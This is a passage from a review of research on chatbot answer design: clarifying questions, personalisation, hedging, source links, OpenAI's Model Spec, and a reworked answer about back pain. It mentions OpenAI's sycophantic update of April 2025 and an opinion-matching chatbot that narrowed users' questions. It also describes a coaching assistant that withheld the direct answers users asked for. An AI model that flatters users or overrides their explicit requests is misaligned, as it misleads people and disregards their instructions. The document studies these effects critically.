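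Zheng and colleagues cite two other experiments from 2026. Sayres and colleagues found that questions about a person's circumstances made health answers feel more relevant. Jung and colleagues found that clarifying questions raised trust but could demand more effort. Zheng and colleagues' participants mostly didn't mind the effort, perhaps because they only had to pick one of two options.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should double-check the parts of an answer it has asked about and show which requirements it has checked. They didn't test either idea.

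### Ideas that rest on interviews and comments

Participants and researchers have proposed other changes, for which these studies offer people's remarks but no test:

| Proposal | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Have plans cover setbacks | Wang and Liu's reading of their fourteen interviews |
| Show a trust level when the user points at a link | A comment from one of Bink and colleagues' participants |
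| Let users ask the coaching assistant for a direct answer | Comments from several of Bink and colleagues' participants |
| Show suggestions on a map | Two of Ma and colleagues' eight participants |
| Let users close cards they don't need | One of Ma and colleagues' participants |

People who request a feature would probably like it, but their request is weak evidence that it would help them. For example, showing a trust level beside each link might help people avoid bad websites, or it might give them another reason not to read the linked page.

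### When one aim gets in the way of another

Personalisation is the usual way to fix generic answers, but it can narrow what people see. When Ma and colleagues told ExploreLLM that they liked art and ramen, three of its eight cards for Tokyo were about art or ramen. That helps with choosing where to eat, but a visitor who would have loved the city's gardens might never think to ask about them. The researchers instructed the model to offer diverse options but didn't check whether it did. One participant who asked about the best time to visit found the options almost identical.

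The narrowing could matter more on contested subjects. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion led people to ask more one-sided questions. A chatbot that remembers a user's politics could come to have the same effect without anyone intending it. Designers could limit personalisation to matters of taste and circumstance, such as a budget or a medical condition, and leave the user's opinions out of factual answers, though these are sometimes hard to separate.

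Steps that make people think also make looking things up less easy. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such steps reduced over-reliance, even though people rated them less favourably. First-person hedges also made people more accurate but less keen to come back. Clarifying questions made people more satisfied but less careful.

A company that chose designs by user satisfaction would therefore tend to keep the questions and explanations and drop the hedges. A training signal based on users' ratings similarly led to OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025. To avoid this, designers would need to include some wrong answers in their tests and count how many people accept them.

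Designers could also limit the extra steps to questions where a mistake would be serious. If even answers about boiling eggs carried warnings, people would soon learn to ignore warnings, including those about taking two medicines together. Designers could show the relevant sentence from a linked source beside the claim, so that people could compare the two without opening the page. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues list how much of a source to preview among the design choices that still need research.

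### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI sets out its aims in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is.

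Admitting uncertainty fits best under honesty and transparency, and leaving users able to check an answer and make the decision fits under human agency. But the values can conflict. Many of Bink and colleagues' participants asked the assistant for a direct answer, which a model that follows instructions would give. The assistant held back to strengthen people's own judgement.

The new version also drops much of the earlier guidance on style, because OpenAI thinks more capable models need to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. This leaves more decisions to the model, such as how long an answer should be or how to word a doubt. The experiments on hedging suggest that such details can change what users do.

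The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave. It is not evidence that ChatGPT does behave this way, or that users rely on its answers more appropriately when it does.

### One answer, revised

Someone whose lower back has ached for a week might ask whether a traction device would help. A typical poor answer might begin, "Yes, traction can relieve low back pain by gently stretching the spine and taking pressure off the discs and nerves", and continue with four paragraphs on types of device, how long to use them and other treatments. This answer is fluent and plausible, but wrong according to the Cochrane review. Only a third of the participants in Bink and colleagues' study got this question right.

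A revised answer might read:

> Probably not. A Cochrane review, which combines the results of clinical trials, found that traction makes little or no difference to low back pain (link to the review). The many websites that recommend it often explain how it might work without showing that it does. I'm not sure what is causing your pain. Do you have any pain, numbness or weakness in your legs? Numbness around the groin or trouble controlling your bladder or bowels needs urgent medical help.

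The evidence for these changes varies:

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A brief reason for the answer | Tested by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues: people follow the answer more often, whether it is right or wrong |
| A link to the source | Tested by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues: people follow right answers more and wrong ones less, but many never open it |
| A link to a review of trials in particular | Untested |
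| "I'm not sure" in the first person | Tested by Kim, Liao and colleagues: people rely less on wrong answers, and slightly less on right ones |
| Doubt about the cause only, not the whole answer | Untested |
| A warning that many websites disagree | Untested; Bink and colleagues' longer coaching had no clear effect on accuracy |
| A question about the person's symptoms | Tested by Zheng and colleagues for shopping and travel: people feel better understood but check less |
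| Asking the question after the answer | Not tested by Zheng and colleagues, whose questions came first |
| A short answer with an offer of more | Based on complaints and interviews |
| Advice on when to get urgent help | Untested here, but ordinary medical caution |

Nobody has tested these changes together, and their benefits may not simply add up. In the results with Theta, an explanation cancelled most of the links' benefit when the answer was wrong. The most important change is that the answer is now correct, which no layout or wording can guarantee. If the chatbot had misread the review and written "Probably yes" in the same style, with the same link, many users would have found that convincing too.
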